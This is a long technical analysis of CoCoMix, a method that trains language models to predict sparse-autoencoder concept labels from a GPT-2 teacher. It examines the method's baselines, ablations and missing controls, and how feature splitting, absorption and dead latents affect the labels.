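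The same reasoning applies to the test on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Tack and colleagues trained students on it with GPT-2 still as the teacher, although GPT-2 had been trained on general web pages. The distilled student fell behind the student with plain training partway through, while the CoCoMix student stayed ahead. The concept labels were therefore useful on text unlike the autoencoder's training data. But this doesn't show that they represented mathematical concepts, since labels that depend on the next token could carry useful information even if the latents behind them were general.

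The distillation baseline may also be weaker than it could be. The teacher's term has only about 9 percent of the total weight. Lu and Liu found that stronger teachers work best with higher weights. For a 0.7-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, a weight of 60 percent worked best on the training distribution and improved perplexity by 1.8 percent. The 69-million-parameter CoCoMix student also has a larger teacher, but distillation improved its OpenWebText perplexity by only 0.4 percent. Tack and colleagues don't list the other weights they tried.

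Even a well-tuned distillation baseline can be improved without using concepts, at least when the teacher is larger than the student. For the first 30 percent of training, Cai and colleagues blended neighbouring tokens into one position in the text given to both teacher and student. Compared with ordinary distillation, this lowered the loss by 0.025 in a 135-million-parameter student and by 0.020 in a 0.5-billion-parameter one. These gains are similar in size to CoCoMix's advantage over distillation on OpenWebText, which was between 0.020 and 0.031.

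Cai and colleagues also replaced their 1.7-billion-parameter teacher for the first half of training with each of three weaker ones: an early checkpoint of the same teacher and two fully trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters. All three students ended within 0.003 of the loss from standard distillation. Using a weaker teacher early on neither helped nor hurt, so a teacher's weakness is unlikely to be an advantage in itself.

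### What the ablations isolate

Tack and colleagues ran their ablations mainly on the 69-million-parameter student, trained on 20 billion tokens. The teacher, GPT-2, is larger than that student, so these ablations can't directly show why CoCoMix helps students larger than GPT-2.

One ablation tested concept prediction and concept-vector insertion separately. Predicting the concepts without inserting them lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting vectors without the concept loss had little effect, even though the student still had the extra parameters and positions. Doing both worked best. The labels therefore contribute to the gain at this size, and the added architecture alone doesn't explain it.

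The comparison with pause tokens supports this. Tack and colleagues inserted one pause token per text token at the same layer where CoCoMix inserts its concepts. Papernotes lists perplexities of 25.3 for plain next-token training, 25.1 for pause tokens and 24.7 for CoCoMix, so extra positions alone gave about a third of the improvement. If the pause-token model is as wide as the plain baseline, which would match CoCoMix's active parameter count, it also used about 9 percent more computation than CoCoMix. Tack and colleagues report that CoCoMix also outperformed pause tokens combined with distillation, a useful control because that student has both a teacher and the extra positions.

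These controls are missing for the larger students, where they matter more because the doubled sequence passes through a larger share of the layers. Pause tokens could account for a different share of the gain there.

The simpler version of CoCoMix, which adds each concept vector to the token's hidden state, still did better than next-token prediction. Based on the published dimensions, it uses about the same computation per token as the plain baseline, because the sequence keeps its original length and the student is narrower. Comparing these two is therefore the paper's fairest comparison in terms of computation, apart from the computation needed to produce the labels. Repeating this comparison with the largest student would show whether concept targets can save computation at that size.

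The most direct evidence on the choice of concepts comes from comparing a student trained on attribution labels with one trained on activation labels. Both had the same architecture, teacher, dictionary and number of labels. The attribution-trained student reached the other's final perplexity with 17.5 percent fewer tokens, about 16.5 billion instead of 20 billion.

This difference may be large compared with CoCoMix's total gain. When Lu and Liu extended their 0.7-billion-parameter model's training from 10 to 30 billion tokens, its perplexity fell from 21.2 to 16.3. On that curve, a 17.5 percent saving in tokens corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.045, nearly twice CoCoMix's advantage over next-token prediction in the smallest student. A 69-million-parameter model improves less with additional text, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, activation labels may have given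 little benefit over plain training. If so, most of the gain depends on how the labels are chosen.

However, this result doesn't show why attribution works better. Unlike activation labels, attribution labels depend on the next token, so they may help either by selecting important concepts or by giving the student a second version of the next-token task at an earlier layer. Producing attribution labels also takes more extra computation than the student saves by training on fewer tokens. If the labels were computed afresh for each run, the smallest student would need about a third more total computation than with activation labels to reach the same perplexity.

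Another ablation replaced the concept labels with the teacher's whole hidden state. A two-layer network predicted that state's 768 numbers from the student's hidden state, and the student then compressed the prediction and inserted it as in CoCoMix. Tack and colleagues tried three losses: absolute error, squared error and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. All three did worse than CoCoMix. Tack and colleagues suggest that the teacher's hidden state contains noise that the autoencoder leaves out.

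That explanation is plausible, but the two designs differ in more than the autoencoder. CoCoMix's targets depend on the next token, whereas the teacher's hidden state depends only on the text so far. CoCoMix also trains the student to predict discrete labels, while hidden-state regression trains it to match continuous values, which may need a different loss weight. Comparing hidden-state regression with *activation* labels would be cleaner, because neither target depends on the next token. If activation labels also do little better than plain training, the autoencoder may matter less than the attribution step.

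The steering examples address the separate question of whether the student learned what the teacher's latents represent. On the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", raising a latent for politics and law made the student write about White House policy and GPT-2 write about a law on public data. Raising a latent for dollars on the ticket prompt made both models mention prices. Other outputs are harder to judge. GPT-2 wrote "iphone app" on the ticket prompt even without steering, so its text about iPhones after steering with the "Phone" latent is weak evidence that the latent had an effect. The latent for months and years made the student write "by the end of the year" followed by broken fragments about tickets. Tack and colleagues don't compare these examples with steering on random latents. Even reliable steering would show only that the student can use the concepts, and the student's lower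 perplexity could still have another cause.

### Gains without an external autoencoder

ConceptLM improves on next-token prediction without a teacher or an SAE. Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2 architectures, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 billion tokens of OpenWebText. They compared ConceptLM with the standard model, a deeper model with about as many parameters as ConceptLM, and ContextLM, an earlier design that processes groups of tokens but has no explicit vocabulary of concepts.

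| Model, largest size | OpenWebText perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 14.99 | 43.9% |
| Parameter-matched GPT-2 | 14.94 | 43.5% |
| ContextLM | 14.60 | 45.0% |
| ConceptLM | 14.40 | 45.1% |

ConceptLM's perplexity is 3.6 percent lower than the parameter-matched model's, a slightly larger gain than the 2.8 percent for CoCoMix's largest student. The baselines and training lengths differ, so these figures don't show which method is better. The methods clearly differ in how much computation they add, because ConceptLM's added layers process one position for every four tokens, while CoCoMix adds a position for every token. Liu and colleagues report that ConceptLM matched their largest standard model with 76 percent of the tokens and 81 percent of the computation.

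ContextLM's results show how much of such a gain can come from architecture. On OpenWebText, it achieved 63 to 82 percent of ConceptLM's improvement over the parameter-matched models, depending on size. At the largest size, its accuracy nearly matched ConceptLM's.

When Liu and colleagues removed ConceptLM's concept losses but kept its architecture, the effect was small. With the losses, average perplexity was slightly lower and average accuracy was 40.3 percent instead of 39.6. Most of the perplexity difference came from LAMBADA, and perplexity on web text was 12.64 in both cases. CoCoMix's ablations suggest that its labels matter more, since inserting vectors without the concept loss had little effect. The two results don't contradict each other, because the methods use quite different targets.

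The advantage may also be smaller for models that have already trained for a long time. When Liu and colleagues added concept layers to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens, it averaged 47.6 percent on four benchmarks. The unmodified model reached 47.5 percent after the same additional training, and a version with two added ordinary layers reached 47.2 percent.

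Concepts defined by word meaning can help too. *Beyond Tokens* reports lower perplexity and better robustness on text from new domains, so an SAE is not the only source of useful concept targets. No experiment has directly compared CoCoMix's SAE with either alternative, so we don't know whether it provides anything that simpler targets don't.

### Missing controls

Tack and colleagues do not report training a student on randomly chosen latents. A simple control would choose four of the 32 active latents at random for each token. The labels would still describe the teacher's state, but their ranking would carry no information. If this student matched the one trained on activation labels, choosing the strongest latents would have no benefit. If it matched the one trained on attribution labels, ranking the latents would have no benefit.

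Shuffled labels would test whether the labels need to fit the text. The shuffling would have to move labels between positions, for example by giving each token the labels of a random token elsewhere in the corpus. This would keep the labels' overall frequencies but remove their connection to the context, so any remaining gain would have to come from a general effect such as regularisation. Renaming all the latents in a fixed way would change nothing, because the index numbers are arbitrary.

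Using labels from an autoencoder with random weights would test whether the dictionary has to be learned. Its latents would correspond to random directions in the teacher's space, and there would be no reason to expect them to match meaningful features. Similar hidden states would still tend to produce the same largest pre-activations, so the labels would still roughly encode the teacher's state. If they worked almost as well as labels from a trained autoencoder, the student would be benefiting from that rough encoding rather than from concepts in any ordinary sense.

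The most informative control may be one without a teacher. The student would have an additional next-token prediction head at the layer where CoCoMix attaches its concept head, with a loss weight of 0.1, and would feed the predicted tokens back into the sequence the way CoCoMix feeds back its predicted concepts. It would get the extra positions and an early version of the next-token task, but no SAE latents. Since attribution labels depend on the next token, this control could reproduce much of CoCoMix's gain. It would also take less compute because it needs no concept labels.

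GPT-2 is the only teacher that has supplied concepts so far. Lu and Liu's experiments with ordinary distillation show how much the teacher can matter. For the same 1.7-billion-parameter student, perplexity on the training distribution ranged from 2.9 percent worse to 4.3 percent better across their 24 teachers. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher made the student worse on all three measures when the teacher had trained on 10 billion tokens, but better on all three when it had trained on 300 billion. Training the teacher for longer didn't always help, though. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's average gain on benchmarks peaked at 4.3 percent when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8 percent at 300 billion.

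All of the CoCoMix results above come from Tack and colleagues' own runs. Liu and colleagues also train GPT-2 architectures on OpenWebText, so their main comparisons would have been a natural place to test CoCoMix independently, but they cite the method without including it there.

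## What do feature splitting and absorption do to the labels?

A latent works best as a label if it fires wherever its feature is present and no other latent represents the same feature. Sparse autoencoder latents often meet neither condition. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. In feature absorption, a broad latent stops firing on certain cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

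Tack and colleagues do not report measuring feature splitting or absorption in their autoencoder. The effects on the choice of labels follow fairly directly from the formulas, but any effect on the student is again an inference.

### One feature, several latents

The standard example of splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same one-layer transformer. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a code that writes data as long strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One fired more on letters, one fired more on digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, many more fired on base64.

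These splits can follow real differences in which token comes next. The digit latent favours another digit much less than the letter latent does, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues also found a broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which favours continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a narrower version for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier". The narrow latent could well be the better label for a student that must predict the next token.

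However, Bricken and colleagues observed that latents can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so a narrow latent may have several broad parents.

### No dictionary size gives basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found no sign of a dictionary size that a designer could pick to end splitting and have each latent stand for one indivisible feature. They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for layer 8 of GPT-2, the same model that CoCoMix uses as its teacher.

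Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries are incomplete. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. It usually did when the latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller one, so these latents carried new information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smallest dictionary reconstructs text containing that phrase unusually badly.

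Large dictionaries had a different problem. Many of their latents were compounds of several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It represents each latent as a combination of about four "meta-latents" from a list of 2,304. For example, it split the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others. Such compounds form because the sparsity constraint favors using fewer active latents. A dictionary with separate latents for "blue" and "square" needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while one with a "blue square" latent needs only one.

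The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so these decompositions are rough. Still, they are evidence against treating CoCoMix's 32,768 latents as the teacher's basic concepts. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the SAE size that works best for the task. For pretraining targets, that would be the size that produces the best student.

### The word that does not start with S

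Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the broad latent still looks correct on most examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few lines, each stating the first letter of a word, and left the last line for the model to complete. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the whole hidden state at the last word, and looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

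In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on the word "short". The model can spell that word, and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

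Chanin and colleagues then removed latent 1085 and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The drop was more than 6, while removing any other latent changed the relative score by well under 0.5. When they took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085 before removing the latent, the removal no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

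Their absorption rate is the number of cases like this one divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A case counts if the probe identifies the letter, every latent for that letter is inactive, and one other latent both points slightly in the probe's direction and affects the answer far more than any other. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

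Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including TopK ones, and the rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) ran the same test at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of 40 active latents per token. BatchTopK fixes this average rather than the number at each token. The autoencoder also spread each letter over three latents on average.

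CoCoMix's autoencoder is similarly sparse, with 32 active latents, but its teacher, layer and training recipe are different, so the 0.49 doesn't carry over. First letters are also a special case, because they seldom matter for predicting the next word. Bussmann and colleagues give another example that is closer to ordinary language. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general latent no longer fired on it.

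### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower an autoencoder's loss at no cost to its reconstruction. Let **u** be the direction for a general feature and **v** the direction for a specific one that never appears without it, both of length one and at right angles. Text with only the general feature has the hidden state **u**, and text with both has **u** + **v**. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

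| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on **u** | Activation on **u** + **v** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | **u** − α**v** | **u** | 1 | 1 − α |
| Specific latent | **v** | **v** + α**u** | 0 | 1 |

On text with both features, the reconstruction is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u} + (\mathbf{v} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$$

which is perfect for every α. The activations sum to 2 − α, however, so an L1 penalty is lowest when α is 1 and the general latent is silent. In one of their simulations, the general feature was present 25 percent of the time and the specific one 5 percent. By this formula, full absorption would lower the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.25.

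CoCoMix's TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but its training also favors silencing the general latent. Doing so frees one of the 32 places for a latent that represents something else, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a BatchTopK autoencoder, without any penalty on activations.

### Split features as labels

Splitting makes the concept loss harder to reduce when the student can't predict which of the split latents will be the label. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for places. After "She flew to", that latent would help the teacher predict the next word whether it was "Paris" or "France", so it would be a fairly dependable label. If the dictionary has separate latents for cities and countries, the label depends on the next word, which the student hasn't seen.

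Under the formula for the lowest reachable loss, the minimum rises by (log m)/4 when m equally likely siblings replace one certain label, because the loss is an average over four labels. For three siblings, the minimum rises from 1.39 to 1.66. If all four labels split this way, the increase is the full log m, or 1.10 for three siblings. The concept loss has a weight of 0.1, so these increases add 0.03 and 0.11 to the total loss.

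A higher minimum loss doesn't by itself make the student worse, since no amount of training could remove that part of the loss. The practical problem is noise in the updates, which the structure of the prediction head may limit. The signal that reaches the student's lower layers is a sum over latents of each latent's head weights multiplied by the error in its probability. If the sibling latents "city" and "country" have nearly the same head weights, overestimating one's probability and underestimating the other's produces two terms that almost cancel. The lower layers could therefore learn "place" even though the loss treats the siblings as unrelated. But the student has to learn that the siblings are related, and each has fewer training examples than a single "place" latent would.

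There is no such penalty when the student can infer the sibling feature from the text. For example, a base64 token itself shows whether it consists of letters or digits. Activation labels are always predictable in principle, so splitting is a bigger problem for attribution labels.

Sibling features that fire together cause a different problem, because they can fill several of the four label places. If three labels are versions of the same feature, the loss assigns three quarters of the target probability to that feature and leaves one place for everything else the teacher used.

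Splitting can also remove a useful feature from the labels. Suppose a latent has an estimated help of 0.8, and a larger dictionary replaces it with four latents that point in the same direction, each with a quarter of the activation. The estimate is proportional to the activation, so each of the four has an estimated help of 0.2. If the four latents with the highest estimates become the labels, and four unrelated latents have estimates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, the labels no longer include the feature that had the highest estimate before the split.

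Exact duplicates like these should be rare, because they would waste three of the autoencoder's 32 places. Partial overlap is more plausible, especially at simple tokens that don't need all 32.

The preprint's formula would make overlapping labels more common, because it also includes latents that the TopK step set to zero. Suppose one of two sibling latents is active with a pre-activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.4, which gives an estimated help of 0.8. The other has a pre-activation of 0.9, slightly too low for TopK to keep. Its decoder direction is similar to the first's, so its gradient is too, say −0.35, and its estimated help is about 0.3. Both can become labels even though only one fired.

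### Absorbed features as labels

Absorption replaces a general label with a specific one. Suppose that at the word "Lily" the general direction for female words has an estimated help of 0.5 and the part specific to "Lily" has 0.1. Without absorption, the two latents score 0.5 and 0.1, and the general one probably becomes a label. With full absorption, the "Lily" latent's decoder direction contains both parts, so it scores 0.6 and the general latent scores zero. The total estimated help is unchanged, but it now all belongs to a latent that identifies a single name.

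The student learns little from that label. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents are often tied to variants of one token, and the student already has the current token as input. A label for female words is also easy to predict at "Lily", but it would train the student to represent "Lily", "Sue" and "girl" in a similar way. The student can still learn this similarity from next-token prediction, as ordinary models do, so absorption probably removes some help rather than adding a serious error.

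The concept loss also lowers the student's score for the general latent at these tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent doesn't necessarily mean the information is missing. CoCoMix's loss comes close to treating it that way, since it lowers the score of every latent that isn't a label. At "Lily", every update lowers the student's score for female words. Because the exception is always the same word, the student can learn it exactly, and would end up with a concept of female words that leaves out "Lily".

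The limit of four labels often omits more labels than absorption does. Suppose a general feature is present at 100 tokens, and its latent becomes a label as often as the average active latent does, which is 4 times in 32. Without absorption, about 12 of the 100 tokens would have the label. With an absorption rate of 0.49, about 6 would. The limit therefore removes about 88 labels, and absorption removes about 6 more. For a feature that nearly always ranks among the top four, absorption would instead account for most of the missing labels.

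The two omissions also affect the student differently. If a latent is a label in one out of eight similar contexts, a well-trained student gives it a probability of one eighth divided by four, or 1/32. At most 31 other latents can have a higher probability, so the concept is always among the 32 that the student passes to its later layers. An absorbed latent is never a label in the affected contexts, so its probability there falls towards zero and the later layers may not receive the concept at all. Absorption can therefore do more damage at each affected token, even though it affects fewer tokens.

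### Gaps in steering

Absorption matters less for adding a concept than for removing one. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the general latent's decoder direction is still exactly **u**, so raising its activation adds the right feature to any text. But the encoder already leaves the general latent at zero on words where another latent has absorbed the feature, so setting it to zero there does nothing.

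Chanin and colleagues found similarly uneven results in an editing experiment on a finished model. They switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. The edits worked best at layers 7 to 9, where they changed the model's answer substantially on average. But the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, and the edits worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption would explain this pattern, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

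A CoCoMix student could have gaps even when it is steered toward a concept. Tack and colleagues steer by multiplying the concept's score by a constant. If the score is 8 in an ordinary context, multiplying it by 5 adds 32. If training has pushed the score down to 1 at an absorbed word, the same multiplication adds only 4, and a negative score would become more negative. Adding a fixed amount to the score would avoid this. Comparing the two methods would also be a simple way to check for inherited gaps, because their effects should differ most at words that other latents have absorbed.

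### Can pre-activations bring back an absorbed concept?

Since the preprint's formula can also label latents that didn't fire, it might seem to solve the problem of absorption. However, the encoder itself creates the gap. On text with both features, the general latent's pre-activation is

$$(\mathbf{u} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}) \cdot (\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}) = 1 - \alpha$$

With full absorption, the general feature's pre-activation is zero, so its attribution score is also zero, however large the gradient. If α is 0.7, the pre-activation is 0.3, and a general feature with an estimated help of 0.5 would score 0.15.

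Absorption is often partial when features vary in strength. In another simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 when both features were at full strength. Its activation fell to 0.12 when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. Linear extrapolation puts the pre-activation at 0.75 at about −0.03, so the preprint's formula would give the general latent a small score with the wrong sign. Pre-activations can therefore recover a latent that narrowly missed the TopK cut, but they help little when another latent has fully absorbed its feature.

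A designer could bypass the encoder and multiply the hidden state by each latent's decoder direction instead. For the general latent this gives **u** · (**u** + **v**) = 1, as if no absorption had taken place. But the specific latent's decoder direction now also contains **u**. Scaled to length one, its dot product with a hidden state containing only the general feature is 0.71, so the "short" latent would look active on every word that starts with S. With 32,768 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, there would be many more such false matches, which the encoder learns, among other things, to suppress.

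### Matryoshka autoencoders

Changing how the autoencoder is trained has worked better, at least for first letters. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka design that Martin-Linares and Ling built on. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

where **ĥ** with the subscript m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In their main experiment, M contains 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They add a standard auxiliary term, which this formula omits.

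Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" latent comes later. If the general latent doesn't fire on "Lily", the smallest reconstruction lacks the female feature and its error rises. The general latent therefore has to fire on "Lily" too, so the later latent can represent only what is specific to that name.

| Gemma-2-2B, 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
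|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since the nested losses rule out a shortcut that saves active latents. When Bussmann and colleagues ran the language model on the reconstructions, its predictions at the less sparse settings were about as good as with other autoencoders. Training took about 50 percent longer, but a designer would have to train the autoencoder only once. On almost all of their measures, Matryoshka autoencoders also improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the alternatives often got worse.

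Nothing in the Matryoshka loss prevents absorption between two latents that enter at the same nested size, and Martin-Linares and Ling point out that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or compound. A general latent and its specific relative will also fire together more often, so both could take up label places at the same token. Using two places seems acceptable, because each label would then represent its own part of the meaning.

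The nesting has another advantage for CoCoMix. The first 2,048 latents tend to represent broad features, and a designer could use only those as possible labels. The smallest student's prediction head would shrink from 16.8 million weights to about 1 million, and the labels might be closer to the abstract concepts that Tack and colleagues set out to teach. However, the student would lose the narrow latents, including those that favour "dataset" over "denominator". An experiment would be needed to find out whether the broader labels are better.

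### Filtering and merging latents

A designer who keeps the existing autoencoder could remove near-duplicates from each token's labels. Starting from the top latent, the program would skip any candidate whose decoder direction was too similar to one it had already chosen. This takes little computation, but the similarity threshold is hard to set. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries, they counted latents as similar above a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2, but above 0.4 for Gemma 2.

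If the latents for commas and periods each consist of equal parts "punctuation" and something of their own, their cosine similarity is 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both, while a threshold of 0.4 would drop one. Neither threshold is likely to catch an absorbing latent such as "short", which contains only a small component of the general direction. A filter also can't recover a feature whose score is split among so many latents that none of them reaches the top four.

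In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) address overlap more directly through their selection rule. They build small classifiers from SAE latents and argue that large pools of concepts lead to duplication and splitting. At each step, they compare the current classifier with a stronger teacher and add the latent that best accounts for the remaining difference. A near-duplicate of a latent already in the set accounts for little of that difference, so it scores poorly. On image and text classification, they report accuracy close to the teacher's with far fewer concepts than comparable methods.

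CoCoMix could apply the same principle at each token. After choosing one label, it would score every other latent only on the part of its decoder direction that the chosen labels don't cover. The choice between the comma and period latents would then depend on what distinguishes them. But Stammer and colleagues choose one set of concepts for a whole task, and nobody appears to have tried choosing labels for single tokens this way.

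Merging siblings would solve the problem of divided scores. The program would add up the scores within each group of similar latents and use the group as the label, so four siblings with scores of 0.2 each would count as one concept with a score of 0.8. Merging would also remove the extra loss caused by unpredictable switching between siblings. But the labels would no longer distinguish between the siblings, even where the difference helps predict the next token.

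Forming the groups is the difficult part. If the program links every pair of similar latents, a chain of links can put two latents with little in common in the same group. A compound latent such as "blue square" also belongs in two groups, one with "blue" and one with "square".

Meta-latents avoid that restriction because each latent can contribute to several of them. They might also reverse some absorption. In Leask and colleagues' examples, the Einstein latent's meta-latents include one for words that start with a capital E, and the rugby latent's include one for words that start with R. These look like general features that specific latents have absorbed. If CoCoMix passed each latent's attribution score on to its meta-latents and used the top four meta-latents as labels, the general feature could become a label again on words where its own latent does not activate.

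Predicting 2,304 meta-latents would require a head with only 1.2 million weights in the smallest student. But the existing meta-SAE was trained on a different GPT-2 dictionary and leaves nearly half the variance in that dictionary's decoder directions unexplained, so labels based on it would be considerably coarser than the latents they replaced.

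## What do dead latents, unstable dictionaries and missing information do to the labels?

Splitting and absorption change which latent fires for a feature. An autoencoder can also have latents that never fire, learn a different dictionary when its random initialization changes, or lack a latent for some information the teacher uses. Tack and colleagues report no measurements of these flaws in their autoencoder, so most of what follows about the student is inference.

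### Why latents die

In a TopK autoencoder, the reconstruction loss updates a latent only at tokens where its pre-activation is among the K_SAE largest. If training moves the latent's encoder direction so that this never happens, the latent gets no more updates and usually stays dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents in their experiments died. They also cite another group's autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

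Most of their improvement comes from two changes. One is to start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The latent then fires at first on hidden states that its own direction can help to reconstruct, which plausibly makes its early updates more useful. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes the reconstruction error **e** = **h** − **ĥ**, selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them), and trains those latents to reconstruct the error:

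$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here **ê** is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. The extra term gives dead latents a gradient again and adds about 10 percent to the computation needed for training. With both changes, 7 percent of the 16 million latents in the largest autoencoder were dead. Gao and colleagues say that AuxK generally eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training.

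The CoCoMix autoencoder comes from the same researchers and is about 500 times smaller, so it probably has few dead latents. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives some indirect support. It describes a different set of GPT-2 autoencoders, each with about 25,000 latents and trained with an L1 penalty. Every latent was alive from layer 6 upwards, but only 80 to 83 percent were alive in the first three layers.

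AuxK isn't always this effective. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, finds that dead latents become more common when only 15 latents are active on average, even with an auxiliary loss. Matryoshka autoencoders had more dead latents than BatchTopK ones, though an auxiliary loss adapted to the nested design reduced the number. A designer who switches to a Matryoshka autoencoder to reduce absorption should check for dead latents.

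Many of the dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* still fired occasionally. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about 2,000 times in a student's 20 billion training tokens, so it could still be used as a label a few times. The number of dead latents also depends on the text, since a latent that is dead on 64-token web passages might fire on longer passages or on mathematics.

### Dead latents as labels

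A latent that never fires never becomes a label under activation ranking. The student quickly learns to give it a low score, and the main drawback is wasted parameters. If 7 percent of the CoCoMix dictionary were dead, the dead latents, about 2,300 of them, would take up 1.2 million weights in the smallest student's prediction head, or 1.7 percent of its active parameters. The compression matrix would contain another 1.2 million unused weights.

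The preprint's formula computes attribution from pre-activations, so it can select inactive latents, including dead ones. If it selects a dead latent, the student has to predict a concept that never appears in the autoencoder's description of any text.

A label that refers to a dead latent may still be useful. AuxK trains dead latents on the part of the hidden state that the active latents miss, so a dead latent's direction may represent something real that the dictionary otherwise lacks. But the latent doesn't fire on any text, so nobody can interpret the label by reading examples. Counting how often each latent fires and how often it becomes a label would show whether CoCoMix uses dead latents as labels.

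### The near-zero columns in the compression matrix

In the 386-million-parameter student, 5.8 percent of the compression matrix's columns are shorter than 0.01. Tack and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the student learned to ignore unhelpful concepts from a weak teacher. Weight decay alone is too weak to explain the short columns over 20 billion training tokens, but it could explain them over 200 billion.

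At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay setting, which is 0.1 here. Nothing else changes a column that the student never selects. The learning rate for this student peaks at 0.0003 and follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of that, which makes the average about 55 percent of the peak. After T steps, the share of the column's starting length that remains is roughly

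$$\exp(-0.1 \times 0.55 \times 0.0003 \times T)$$

The preprint gives no starting length for the columns. If the weights start with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02, a column of 1,024 weights has a length of about 0.64. With PyTorch's default initialization for linear layers, the length would be about 0.10.

| Training run | Steps | Share of length left | Starting at 0.64 | Starting at 0.10 |
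|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 40,000 | 52% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 200 billion tokens | 382,000 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

At 20 billion tokens, a column that the student never selected would finish below 0.01 only if it started below about 0.02. At 200 billion tokens, every such column would finish below 0.01.

Tack and colleagues don't say which run they analysed. In that part of the preprint, they use the smallest student and 20 billion tokens unless they say otherwise. For this measurement they specify the 386-million-parameter student but not the number of tokens, so 20 billion seems more likely. However, they also trained that student on 200 billion tokens for their main comparison.

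The size of AdamW's updates makes the longer run somewhat more plausible. AdamW scales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, unless its gradients are extremely small. One update at the peak rate, or ten consistent updates at the final rate, can change a column's length by about 0.01. A column that the student still selects regularly would be unlikely to stay below 0.01 unless its gradients kept pulling it back to zero. Columns this short more likely belong to concepts that the student stopped selecting long before, in which case something else has to shrink them.

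This estimate assumes that the decay applies to the compression matrix and that the columns went unused for nearly the whole run, but neither is certain. An untrained student's scores are almost random, so most concepts probably reach its top 32 at some point early in training.

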